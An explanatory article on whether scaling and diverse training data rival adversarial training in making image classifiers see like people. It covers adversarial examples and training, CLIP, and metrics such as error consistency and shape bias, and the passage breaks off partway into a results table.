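# Whether scale and diverse data match adversarial training in producing human-like vision

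## What are the two routes to human-like vision?

An image classifier takes a picture's pixels and returns a label such as "dog" or "bicycle". The best classifiers passed human accuracy some years ago on ImageNet, the field's standard collection of labelled photographs. But two observers with the same accuracy may fail on different pictures, and one may identify an animal by its outline while the other uses the texture of its fur. Researchers call a model's vision human-like to the extent that it matches people in respects such as these errors and visual features, as well as in the labels it gives.

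Two ways of training models may produce human-like vision. Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand small, worst-case changes to its input. Scaling trains larger models on far more images, mostly from the web and often with captions in place of labels. Researchers developed adversarial training to defend models against attacks and web-scale training to improve accuracy and breadth, not to imitate people.

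### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini gives the example of a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole. Carlini grants that "no one is going to turn cats into guacamole", but the example matters because it shows how easily someone can make a model perform arbitrarily badly.

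Finding such an image takes the same calculus that trains the model. Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from the correct label. The gradient of the loss shows which way to adjust each of the model's internal weights to lower the loss. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change the image to raise the loss. In the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, every pixel value moves by the same tiny amount, up or down, depending on which raises the loss. Each change is invisible, but a photograph has more than a hundred thousand pixel values, and the effects of the changes add up.

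### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to train on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this idea the form that most later work uses. For a training set of $n$ images it comes to this:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th training image, written as a list of pixel values, $y_i$ is its correct label, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $L$ is the loss. The perturbation $\delta_i$ is a list of small numbers added to the pixel values, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. In the inner maximum, the attacker chooses the allowed perturbation that most increases the loss on each image. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses the weights that keep this worst-case loss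 as low as possible on average. Ordinary training uses the same expression without the inner maximum.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent, a repeated version of the simple attack. For a single image $x$ with label $y$, where $x^{t}$ is the image after $t$ rounds, the next round is:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

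One training step on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, goes as follows. The trainer draws a batch of images and starts each at a random point close to the original. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and keeps only its sign, then moves every pixel value by $\alpha = 2$ brightness levels, on a scale of 0 to 255, in the direction that raises the loss. Some values may now lie more than 8 levels from where they began, which is the limit in this experiment. The projection $\Pi$ pulls those back to the limit. After seven rounds the program has a perturbation $\delta_i^*$ for each image, and only then do the weights change. In the notation of *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), with batch size $N$ and learning rate $\eta$:

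$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i^*,\, y_i)$$

Each update changes the model, so the program has to find new perturbations for the next batch. This search takes most of the computation, since seven rounds of attack plus one update require roughly eight times as much as an ordinary step. Cutting the attack to a single round reduces the computation but loses the benefit when larger perturbations are allowed. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained that way learned to resist the one-step attack but not the repeated one.

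### Budgets, norms and robust accuracy

The size of $\mathcal{S}$ is the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure it. Two norms are most common. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value in the image move by up to 8 brightness levels. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can spread the change across the image or concentrate it in a few values. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values running from 0 to 1, an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 is enough to shift all 150,528 values by about two brightness levels each, or to change nine of them from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone. For comparison, Zack M. Davis (2024), in the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, gives the typical $\ell_2$ distance between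 two ImageNet pictures as about 130.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation an attacker could make within the budget. No one can test every perturbation, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may fool the model on more images.

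Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, and the adversarially trained version scored 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. The drop in clean accuracy is larger on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared two copies of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, which analyses an image by sliding small filters across it. The ordinary copy correctly classified 76.13% of clean images and 0.13% of images attacked with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3. The adversarially trained copy correctly classified 57.90% and 35.16%.

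### The human-prior hypothesis

Why should a security measure that costs a model 18 points of accuracy make it see more as people do? The answer that a group at MIT worked out in 2018 and 2019 begins with what a classifier can use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, that is, if the average of $y\,f(x)$ over all images, written $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]$, is above zero. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

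$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

Ears and tails presumably pass this test. Ilyas and colleagues claim that photographs also contain many useful features that fail it. These are faint patterns that people cannot see but that still predict the label on new photographs. Ordinary training rewards features only for predicting the label, so the model learns both kinds.

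Their best evidence is an experiment with wrong labels. They took a picture of a dog, for example, perturbed it slightly until an ordinary classifier called it a cat, and labelled it "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. They then trained a new model on it and tested that model on untouched photographs with correct labels. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, the model reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. In a harsher variant, every class had its own fixed wrong label, so all the visible evidence pointed to the wrong answer, and the model still reached 43.7% and 64.4%. It can only have learned from the perturbations, so they must have carried real information about the classes.

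Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples exploit no useful feature, so the account does not cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats these examples as a separate class, "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. But the argument about human vision still holds, because there are useful features that people cannot see.

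The argument for adversarial training is based on invariance. People do not change their minds about a picture when its pixels shift by a few brightness levels, and a model that keeps its loss low under all such shifts has to ignore them too. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues therefore expected robust models to be closer to human vision than ordinary ones (*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, 2018). A similar argument uses priors, which are constraints on what a model can learn that the designer sets before any data arrive. Convolution, for example, builds in the idea that an object is the same wherever it appears in the frame. Engstrom and colleagues see adversarial training as "inducing a human prior over the features that models are able to learn".

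Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows where a change to the image would affect the prediction most. The plot looks like noise for ordinary networks, but for robust ones it shows the visible features of the object. When they let an attack on a robust model change the image much more than attacks could during training, the altered image came to resemble the wrong class.

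A network's representation of an image is the list of numbers in its second-to-last layer, which it uses to choose a label. Engstrom and colleagues changed the pixels of one photograph until its representation matched that of a second, unrelated photograph. With an ordinary network, the result still looked like the first photograph, but with a robust network it looked like the second, even for objects from classes absent from its training data.

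Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) went furthest, using a classifier to generate pictures in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They started with a blurry random image and changed it step by step to raise the classifier's score for a chosen class. This produced recognisable, fairly realistic pictures, even though the classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet. The pictures scored 259 on the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then the leading image generator. On a second measure, where lower is better, they scored much worse, at 36.0 compared with BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the Inception Score was high because the pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to inflate the confidence of the separate network used to calculate that score.

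This evidence is suggestive, but most of it consists of pictures. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that claims of human alignment for robust models rested mostly on visualisations of their internal representations. A recognisable picture shows that the model's gradients point towards things people can see, but it doesn't show whether the model sorts ordinary photographs as people do. In the experiments of *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2023), the perceptual quality of the gradients also rose only up to an intermediate level of robustness and then fell.

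### What "scale" means

The other route is scale, a vaguer term than adversarial training. "Scale" can refer to at least four things, and a new model often differs from earlier ones in several of them.

The route through scale and diverse data can vary in four ways. The simplest is the number of training images. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 models whose training sets ranged from about one million images, the size of ImageNet, through 14 million and 300 million to 940 million. The second is the variety of those images. A billion frames from one street camera would have little variety, whereas images from the web include drawings, screenshots, product shots, and good and bad photographs. Scale can also mean the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in the model. ResNet-50 has about 25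 million, and the largest vision transformer that Google has described has 22 billion. The fourth is the kind of supervision, meaning what the model learns from besides the pixels. This may be a category label, a caption, or nothing, as in self-supervised learning, where the model might learn to tell that two crops come from the same picture.

It is hard to tell which of these deserves credit. Geirhos and colleagues found that three self-supervised models called SimCLR coped unusually well with certain kinds of image distortion because of how their training images were prepared, rather than because they learned without labels. When the researchers trained ordinary supervised models with the same random crops, colour shifts and blurring, those models coped just as well.

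### Vision transformers and CLIP

Two inventions turn up in most web-scale models. The vision transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2020, does away with convolution. A small convolutional filter sees only a few neighbouring pixels at a time, so a network needs many layers before information from opposite corners of a picture can meet. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches (a 224-by-224 image gives 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels) and turns each patch into a list of numbers, with a tag for its position. Its layers then relate the patches by attention. From each patch $i$ the model computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all of them lists of $d$ numbers, and gives the patch a new description that mixes the values of all the patches:

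$$\text{new}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when the query of patch $i$ matches the key of patch $j$, wherever $j$ is in the picture. A patch showing an ear can therefore use information from a patch showing a tail even in the first layer. This design has fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolution does, and it helps most when the model has a lot of data from which to learn what convolution builds in.

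CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, changed the supervision. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the web together with their captions. It consists of an image encoder $f$, which in several versions is a vision transformer, and a text encoder $g$, and both produce vectors in a shared space. Training takes a batch of $N$ images $x_i$ with captions $t_i$ and computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image and every caption, $N^2$ numbers in all. It then adjusts both encoders to make each true pair stand out:

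$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand term is small when image $i$ fits its own caption better than it fits the other captions in the batch, and the right-hand term is small when caption $i$ fits its own image best. The temperature $\tau$ is a learned number that sets how sharply the loss penalizes near misses. Researchers call this objective contrastive because it depends only on how the scores of different pairs compare. Salvatore and colleagues report that a photograph of a cat typically scores only about 0.3 against a vague prompt such as "an image of a cat", while white noise scores about 0.25. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the description closest to the image.

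A caption can describe what an object is doing, what it is made of and what is beside it, so it includes more of what people notice than a category label does. But CLIP's caption-matching loss does not penalise sensitivity to tiny changes to an image, and CLIP remains vulnerable to adversarial examples.

### Who expects what

The case for robustness as a precondition rests on the claim that more data will not remove the invisible features, because those features do predict the label. Tsipras and colleagues built a toy problem in which one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and is hard to tamper with. Many other features are each barely informative, but their average is right more than 99% of the time, and a small shift to each of them reverses that average. The researchers prove that any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy on this problem has at most 19% robust accuracy,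 even with infinite data. Ilyas and colleagues concluded more generally that models that are both robust and interpretable will require designers to build human priors into training explicitly.

However, the proof assumes a fixed distribution, so unlimited data means only more samples from that distribution. A faint pattern that separates cats from dogs in ImageNet photographs may not separate them in sketches, cartoons and phone pictures, so it is less useful to a model that must handle all of these. This leaves room for the view that scale and diverse data can produce human-like vision. Geirhos and colleagues found some early support for it when larger training sets improved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image more than new architectures did.

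Researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values and intentions, have followed the dispute closely. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples "a prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception". Davis worries that a learned judgment of which actions look good can be right on nearly all natural inputs and still be unsafe as the target of a powerful search for unnatural ones.

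Forecasts in this literature differ sharply. Davis's essay quotes a 2018 exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about alignment, predicted that gradient descent would leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learns, and that no feasible amount of computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, guessed that adversarial training would probably work given enough model capacity and data. In Christiano's view, the two routes are complementary, and Mądry and colleagues had already found that small networks fail under adversarial training where larger ones succeed.

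In the discussion under *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Wei Dai suspected that adversarial training was "merely patching symptoms" and that networks still relied too heavily on fine detail. Another commenter replied that this had turned out to be false at scale. The commenter argued that networks and brains make different mistakes, but "as you scale both architectures they become more similar", as one should expect of any two roughly Bayesian learners. Dai asked whether size itself was responsible or whether engineers had been deliberately correcting the mismatch as they scaled the models, and whether the similarity would extend to images unlike those in training. The commenter conceded that large models still have adversarial examples, which would merely look less strange to people, and doubted that either networks or humans do very well on images far from any they have seen.

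## How is likeness to human vision measured?

Whether networks become more like people as they grow depends on how likeness is measured. Most researchers show the same images to people and models and compare their answers. Four scores matter most in the dispute over scale and adversarial training. Error consistency measures how much a model and a person make errors on the same images, and misclassification agreement measures how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Shape bias measures whether a model relies on an object's shape or its texture when the two conflict. Odd-one-out accuracy measures whether a model groups objects as people do.

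Much of the human data comes from the model-vs-human benchmark, which Geirhos and colleagues released in 2021 with their comparison of 52 models. Ninety observers gave 85,120 answers in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise that limits how long the brain can keep processing the image, and then picked one of 16 categories, such as chair, dog or airplane. All 17 sets of images are out-of-distribution, meaning that their style or quality differs from that of the training photographs. Some are sketches or silhouettes, and others are photographs degraded by noise, blur, low contrast or rotation. People and models make too few mistakes on clear photographs for a useful comparison.

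### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to compare two observers image by image. Each answer counts only as right or wrong. The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. Some of this agreement is luck. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of the images, even if they never fail on the same one. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, the agreement to expect is:

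$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most there could be. Statisticians know the formula as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A kappa of 1 means that the two observers fail on exactly the same images, 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a negative value means less.

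Suppose a person and a model each classify 100 images and each get 80 right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 64 images and both wrong on about 4, so the expected agreement is 0.68. If they are actually both right on 68 and both wrong on 8, the observed agreement is 0.76, and kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

In the 2020 experiments, on images whose shape and texture conflict, kappa averaged 0.331 between pairs of people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. Convolutional networks agreed with one another much more closely, and kappa reached 0.793 for one pair with quite different designs. A high kappa does not prove that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that reach the same output by different steps.

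### Why unequal accuracy limits the score

Two observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ can agree on at most $1-|p_1-p_2|$ of the images, because the more accurate one must be right on some that the other gets wrong. If a person is 80% accurate and a model is 50% accurate, they agree most when the model misses every image the person misses, plus another 30% of the images. The observed agreement is then 0.7 and the expected agreement 0.5, so kappa cannot exceed 0.4 even when the model repeats every human error.

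The same calculation gives the limit for other models compared with this person:

| Model's accuracy | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.40 |
| 65% | 0.63 |
| 80% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.62 |
| 95% | 0.35 |
| 100% | 0 |

In the 2021 comparison, Geirhos and colleagues found that the more strongly a network was adversarially trained, the more accuracy it lost on distorted images. Rotating the images by 90 degrees led to a 50% drop in accuracy. A low kappa on such images may therefore mean only that the model recognises very little in them. The best web-scale models are more accurate than people on most of the 17 sets, which also lowers the highest kappa they can reach.

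The founding result came from images with conflicting shape and texture, where the shape category counted as the right answer. ResNet-50 gave that answer 18% of the time and the average person 78% of the time. With accuracies this far apart, kappa cannot exceed about 0.12, so ResNet-50's 0.068 is more than half of the maximum possible. The difference in accuracy alone accounts for most of the gap between 0.068 and the human figure of 0.331.

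In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest average kappa that any classifier could reach with the human observers across the whole model-vs-human benchmark. This limit is 0.674, and a classifier would need an accuracy of 67% to reach it. As accuracy approaches 100%, the limit falls to 0, so a model cannot be far better than people at recognising these images and also make the same errors.

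### How much of the ranking is noise?

Researchers used to report kappa without a margin of error. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) provided margins of error and a more concrete way to interpret the score.

Suppose a model copies whether a person is right or wrong on a random share of the images, and answers the rest independently with the same accuracy as the person. Klein and colleagues prove that kappa then equals the share it copies. A model that copied a quarter of the person's results would therefore have a kappa of 0.25, as in the example above.

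If the accuracies differ, a second factor comes in. With $p_1$ for the person's accuracy, $p_2$ for the model's and $p_{\text{copy}}$ for the share copied:

$$\kappa = p_{\text{copy}} \cdot \frac{1 - p_1^2 - (1-p_1)^2}{1 - p_1p_2 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

For the person at 80% and the model at 50%, the fraction is 0.32 / 0.5 = 0.64. The model can copy at most 62.5% of the person's results, because copying that many already makes it right on half the images (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5). Multiplying 0.625 by 0.64 gives 0.4, the same limit as before. The fraction equals 1 whenever the person is right on exactly half the images, whatever the model's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend images of that difficulty for comparing models whose accuracies differ.

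The margins of error come from bootstrapping. Given the two observers' results on $N$ images, the program draws $N$ images at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes kappa for the new list. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the values form the confidence interval. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials. That is roughly the size of the difference between people and machines in the model-vs-human results, where one condition (a single level of blur, for example) has between 160 and 640 images. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many images. As a rule of thumb, Klein and colleagues advise at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%.

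The benchmark's overall scores are steadier than this because they average over many conditions. Klein and colleagues resampled the whole calculation 10,000 times, and the results supported their main conclusion that people agree with one another more than any of the 52 models agrees with them. The order of the models was less certain, as each model's interval overlapped its neighbours'. Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, averaged 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones. This means that about 80 of the 1,326 pairs (6%) swap order in a typical resample.

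CLIP ranks first by kappa, followed by three convolutional networks from the Big Transfer family, trained on 14 million images. Two adversarially trained ResNet-50s, with $\ell_2$ budgets of 5 and 3, come next, just ahead of a network trained on 940 million images. These intervals overlap, so the robust networks' position between large-data models does not show whether adversarial training or training on large datasets works better.

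Wider gaps are more likely to be real. The ResNet-50 with a budget of 5 ranks 5th, while its counterpart with a budget of zero, which amounts to ordinary training, ranks 40th. Even a gap this wide calls for caution, because another ResNet-50 without adversarial training ranks 19th, 21 places above the zero-budget model.

Two models may differ in how human-like they are even if their intervals overlap. All the models classified the same images, so resampling two models' results together and testing the difference between them could distinguish some pairs with overlapping intervals.

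The same human data feeds into Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by how closely they resemble the primate brain and its behaviour. Brain-Score does not store the models' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues simulated them with the copying model. CLIP again came first, and any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

Resampling accounts only for chance. People's accuracies are closer to one another than to the models', so one would expect a higher kappa between people even if people and models all relied on the same features. The gap in kappa between people and models is real, but part of it comes from their difference in accuracy.

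### The human ceiling

People do not agree perfectly with one another, so it would be unfair to expect a model to agree with them more closely than they do. On model-vs-human, the average kappa between two people is 0.43, according to Wolff and colleagues. A model's kappa of 0.28 looks fairly good compared with that figure, though poor compared with a perfect 1. A model can also exceed 0.43, and the best possible score can be as high as 0.674. This is because a model that answered as most observers do would avoid each person's individual errors, and could agree with every one of them better than they agree among themselves.

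Some researchers build the ceiling into the score. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, divide a model's agreement with people by the agreement between people on the same kind of image. Another approach works with correlations. One splits the human answers into two halves and the model's outputs likewise, then computes:

$$\tilde{\rho}_{mh} = \frac{\rho_{mh}}{\sqrt{\rho_{mm}\,\rho_{hh}}}$$

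Here $\rho_{mh}$ is the correlation between model and people, and $\rho_{mm}$ and $\rho_{hh}$ are the correlations between the two halves of the model data and of the human data. The formula corrects for poor agreement between the human halves. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) compares this family of scores with kappa and finds that, across models, the correlation with people follows kappa closely (r = 0.941) and accuracy much less closely (r = 0.484). This is some evidence that kappa's results do not depend on its particular formula.

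Xu and colleagues excluded 11 of the 65 distorted conditions they examined because human accuracy in them was not significantly above chance. When people are guessing, they barely agree with one another, so no correction can make a comparison with a model meaningful.

### Misclassification agreement

In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) argue for a score based on which wrong answers a model gives. In their example, two models fail on the same pictures of bears, but one calls them cats and the other calls them books. Both models get the same kappa when compared with a person who also fails on those pictures.

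Misclassification agreement takes only the images that both observers get wrong. It is again a kappa, this time computed on the labels:

$$\text{MA} = \frac{\tilde{p}_o - \tilde{p}_e}{1 - \tilde{p}_e}, \qquad \tilde{p}_e = \sum_{i=1}^{C} \hat{p}_i^{(A)}\,\hat{p}_i^{(B)}$$

The observed rate $\tilde{p}_o$ is the share of these images on which observers $A$ and $B$ give the same wrong label. The chance rate $\tilde{p}_e$ depends on how often each observer uses each of the $C$ labels on these images, written $\hat{p}_i$ for label $i$. Correcting for chance is necessary because two observers who both say "dog" when unsure will often match by accident.

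If the earlier pair, each 80% accurate with a kappa of 0.25, classify 1,000 images, both are wrong on 80. If they choose the same wrong label on 32 of these, they agree at a rate of 0.4. If each also spreads its wrong answers evenly over 16 categories, the rate expected by chance is 1/16, and misclassification agreement is (0.4 − 0.0625) / (1 − 0.0625) = 0.36. This figure is less reliable when both observers are accurate, because it uses only the images that both get wrong, here 80 of 1,000.

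The two scores often differ. When Xu and colleagues plotted them for every pair of observers on 14 of the model-vs-human sets, many pairs had high error consistency but low misclassification agreement. Most of those pairs came from heavily corrupted images with low accuracy, where the observers failed together but gave different wrong answers. Pairs with the opposite pattern mostly had high accuracy. Mild distortion seems to produce the most informative errors. Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest that it leaves "false leads" in the image, which cause several people, and some models, to choose the same wrong label.

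### Shape bias

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, wanted to know which cue an observer relies on. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface of another, to make 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. An observer who answers "cat" has chosen the shape, and one who answers "elephant" has chosen the texture. The score is:

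$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape choices}}{\text{shape choices} + \text{texture choices}}$$

People scored 95.9% and ResNet-50 scored 22.1%.

The denominator leaves out every answer that matches neither cue, such as "oven" for the elephant-skinned cat. Such answers are common because style transfer makes many images that are hard for anyone to recognise. People named the shape on about 78% of the images, and those answers made up 95.9% of the ones that counted, so roughly a fifth of all human answers must have been left out.

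Shape bias is calculated only from the images on which a model names either the shape or the texture. A model that names the shape on five images, never names the texture, and gives wrong answers on all the others therefore has a shape bias of 100%. For this reason, Wolff and colleagues warn that a model with a high shape bias can still be very poor at recognition. A shape bias should be reported with the share of trials it is based on. The shape is also easier to identify than the texture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim et al. (2026) report that people could identify the shape in 78% of cue-conflict images but the texture in only 42%.

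### Odd-one-out accuracy

Unlike the other scores, odd-one-out accuracy depends on which things look alike rather than on the labels an observer gives, so it can also test models that produce no labels. The main data come from THINGS, a collection of images covering 1,854 kinds of object. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images from different categories and picks the one least like the others. The data set contains 1.46 million such answers from 5,301 online workers.

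Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, put the same question to a model by means of its representations. For each pair of images they compute the cosine similarity of the two lists of numbers $x_i$ and $x_j$:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i \rVert\,\lVert x_j \rVert}$$

For each triplet of images, researchers find the pair that is most similar according to the model, and the remaining image is the model's odd one out. If the similarities are 0.7 for cat and dog, 0.2 for cat and candelabra and 0.3 for dog and candelabra, the odd one out is the candelabra. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model's odd one out matches the person's choice.

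Guessing scores 33.3%. The human ceiling is 67.22% (±1.04 points), estimated from 25 people's answers to each of 1,000 triplets. The ceiling is this low because many triplets have no obvious answer. Few people would hesitate over a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but a knife, a table and a candelabra can be paired in several sensible ways. A model that scores 50% is therefore about halfway between guessing and the ceiling.

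The ceiling also depends on what the model has to predict. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) score models on THINGS triplets against the most common human choice, with a ceiling of 86.3%. Odd-one-out scores from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

Researchers also choose which layer to measure. For ordinary ImageNet classifiers, Muttenthaler and colleagues report whichever of the last two layers scores better; earlier layers score lower. A low score may therefore mean that the information is absent, or that it is present in a form that plain cosine similarity does not capture.

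### Why a model can do well on one score and badly on another

Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, checked whether, among 80 models from Brain-Score, those that ranked high on one measure of likeness to people or brains also ranked high on others. The average correlation across 69 measures was only 0.198. Odd-one-out accuracy correlated more strongly with measures of the first stage of visual processing in the brain than with other measures of behaviour, which is surprising for a task about the meaning of objects. But that comparison uses only 42 models, 13 of which are variants of one small network, and most of its correlations are not statistically significant. The 42 models include two adversarially trained ResNet-50s but not CLIP, so the comparison provides little evidence about how the scores relate among web-scale models.

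Athreya and Malladi tested 45 newer models on four tasks that involve grouping or completing shapes. The models' rankings on different tasks correlated only weakly to moderately (0.15 to 0.62). On silhouettes, 34 models were more accurate than the ten human observers, but only four of those matched the kappa between people. The silhouette test has just 80 images, far fewer than Klein and colleagues recommend, so the exact number of models that match people is uncertain. The general pattern, that most of the more accurate models fall short, is much less uncertain, because both the limit on kappa and any real difference in how these models see would lower their kappa.

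The two scores disagree partly because accuracy affects kappa but not shape bias. Anything that raises a model's preference for shape while lowering its accuracy can therefore make them diverge. In the 2021 comparison, Geirhos and colleagues found that as adversarial training got stronger, shape bias rose steadily while accuracy on distorted images fell. Among web-scale models, Google's 22-billion-parameter vision transformer has a much higher shape bias than an open version of CLIP (0.87 versus 0.60) but a slightly lower kappa.

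On cue-conflict images, shape bias and kappa are not independent. Choosing the shape counts as correct, so a model that does so more often comes closer to human accuracy, which raises the highest kappa it can reach. Geirhos and colleagues found that training a ResNet-50 on repainted pictures raised its shape bias from 21% to 81% and its kappa with people from 0.068 to 0.195, still well below the 0.331 between people. A person and a model may both prefer shape but misidentify different shapes.

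Measured likeness also depends on the choice of images. Odd-one-out triplets use clear photographs of easily named objects, so a model can do well without handling distortion. It can also group a hammer with a saw, as a person would, while recognising each by its texture. A benchmark that averages over mild and severe distortion hides any change in the ranking of models between the two. Xu and colleagues found that convolutional networks agreed with people better than vision transformers did under mild distortion, but worse under severe distortion.

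None of the four scores tests how a model responds to small worst-case changes to an image, which is what adversarial training changes most directly. Each uses a fixed set of images that researchers made without searching for any one model's weaknesses. A model could reach the human ceiling on all four and still label a cat as guacamole after a change that nobody can see. Testing for that requires images made with the models themselves. Controversial stimuli, for example, are images made so that two models confidently disagree about them, and people's answers then show which model is closer to human judgment.

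## Which models make the same recognition errors as people?

The model-vs-human benchmark has the fullest record of which images people and models get wrong. In its first results, from 2021, CLIP came closest to people. The most strongly adversarially trained networks came closer than any other network trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, and they matched one trained on 940 million images. Later web-scale models have done better, but much of that improvement came from blurring the test images.

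### How the 2021 study scored its models

Five of the benchmark's 17 image sets each apply one fixed change. These sets are sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and cue-conflict images. The other twelve alter photographs with changes, most of which vary in strength, such as blur or eidolon distortion, which jumbles the picture locally. Between four and ten people saw each set, and they all saw the same images.

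An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 narrow classes, while the people chose among 16 broad categories. So Geirhos and colleagues averaged a model's probabilities over the narrow classes in each category (all the dog breeds for "dog", for example) and took the category with the highest average. They left out the easiest version of each of the twelve photograph sets, and every level of distortion at which people got fewer than 20% of the images right. They then averaged kappa over people, over levels and finally over the 17 sets, so a set of 160 silhouettes counts as much as the 1,280 cue-conflict images.

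The 52 models included 24 standard convolutional networks, eight self-supervised networks, five vision transformers and five adversarially trained ResNet-50s. The remaining ten had much larger training sets: six Big Transfer networks (BiT-M), two SWSL networks trained on 940 million loosely labelled images, CLIP, and Noisy Student, which was trained on 300 million images labelled by another model.

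| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, budget 0 | 1.3 million | 0.545 | 0.178 |
| ResNet-50, budget 0.5 | 1.3 million | 0.551 | 0.203 |
| ResNet-50, budget 1 | 1.3 million | 0.547 | 0.224 |
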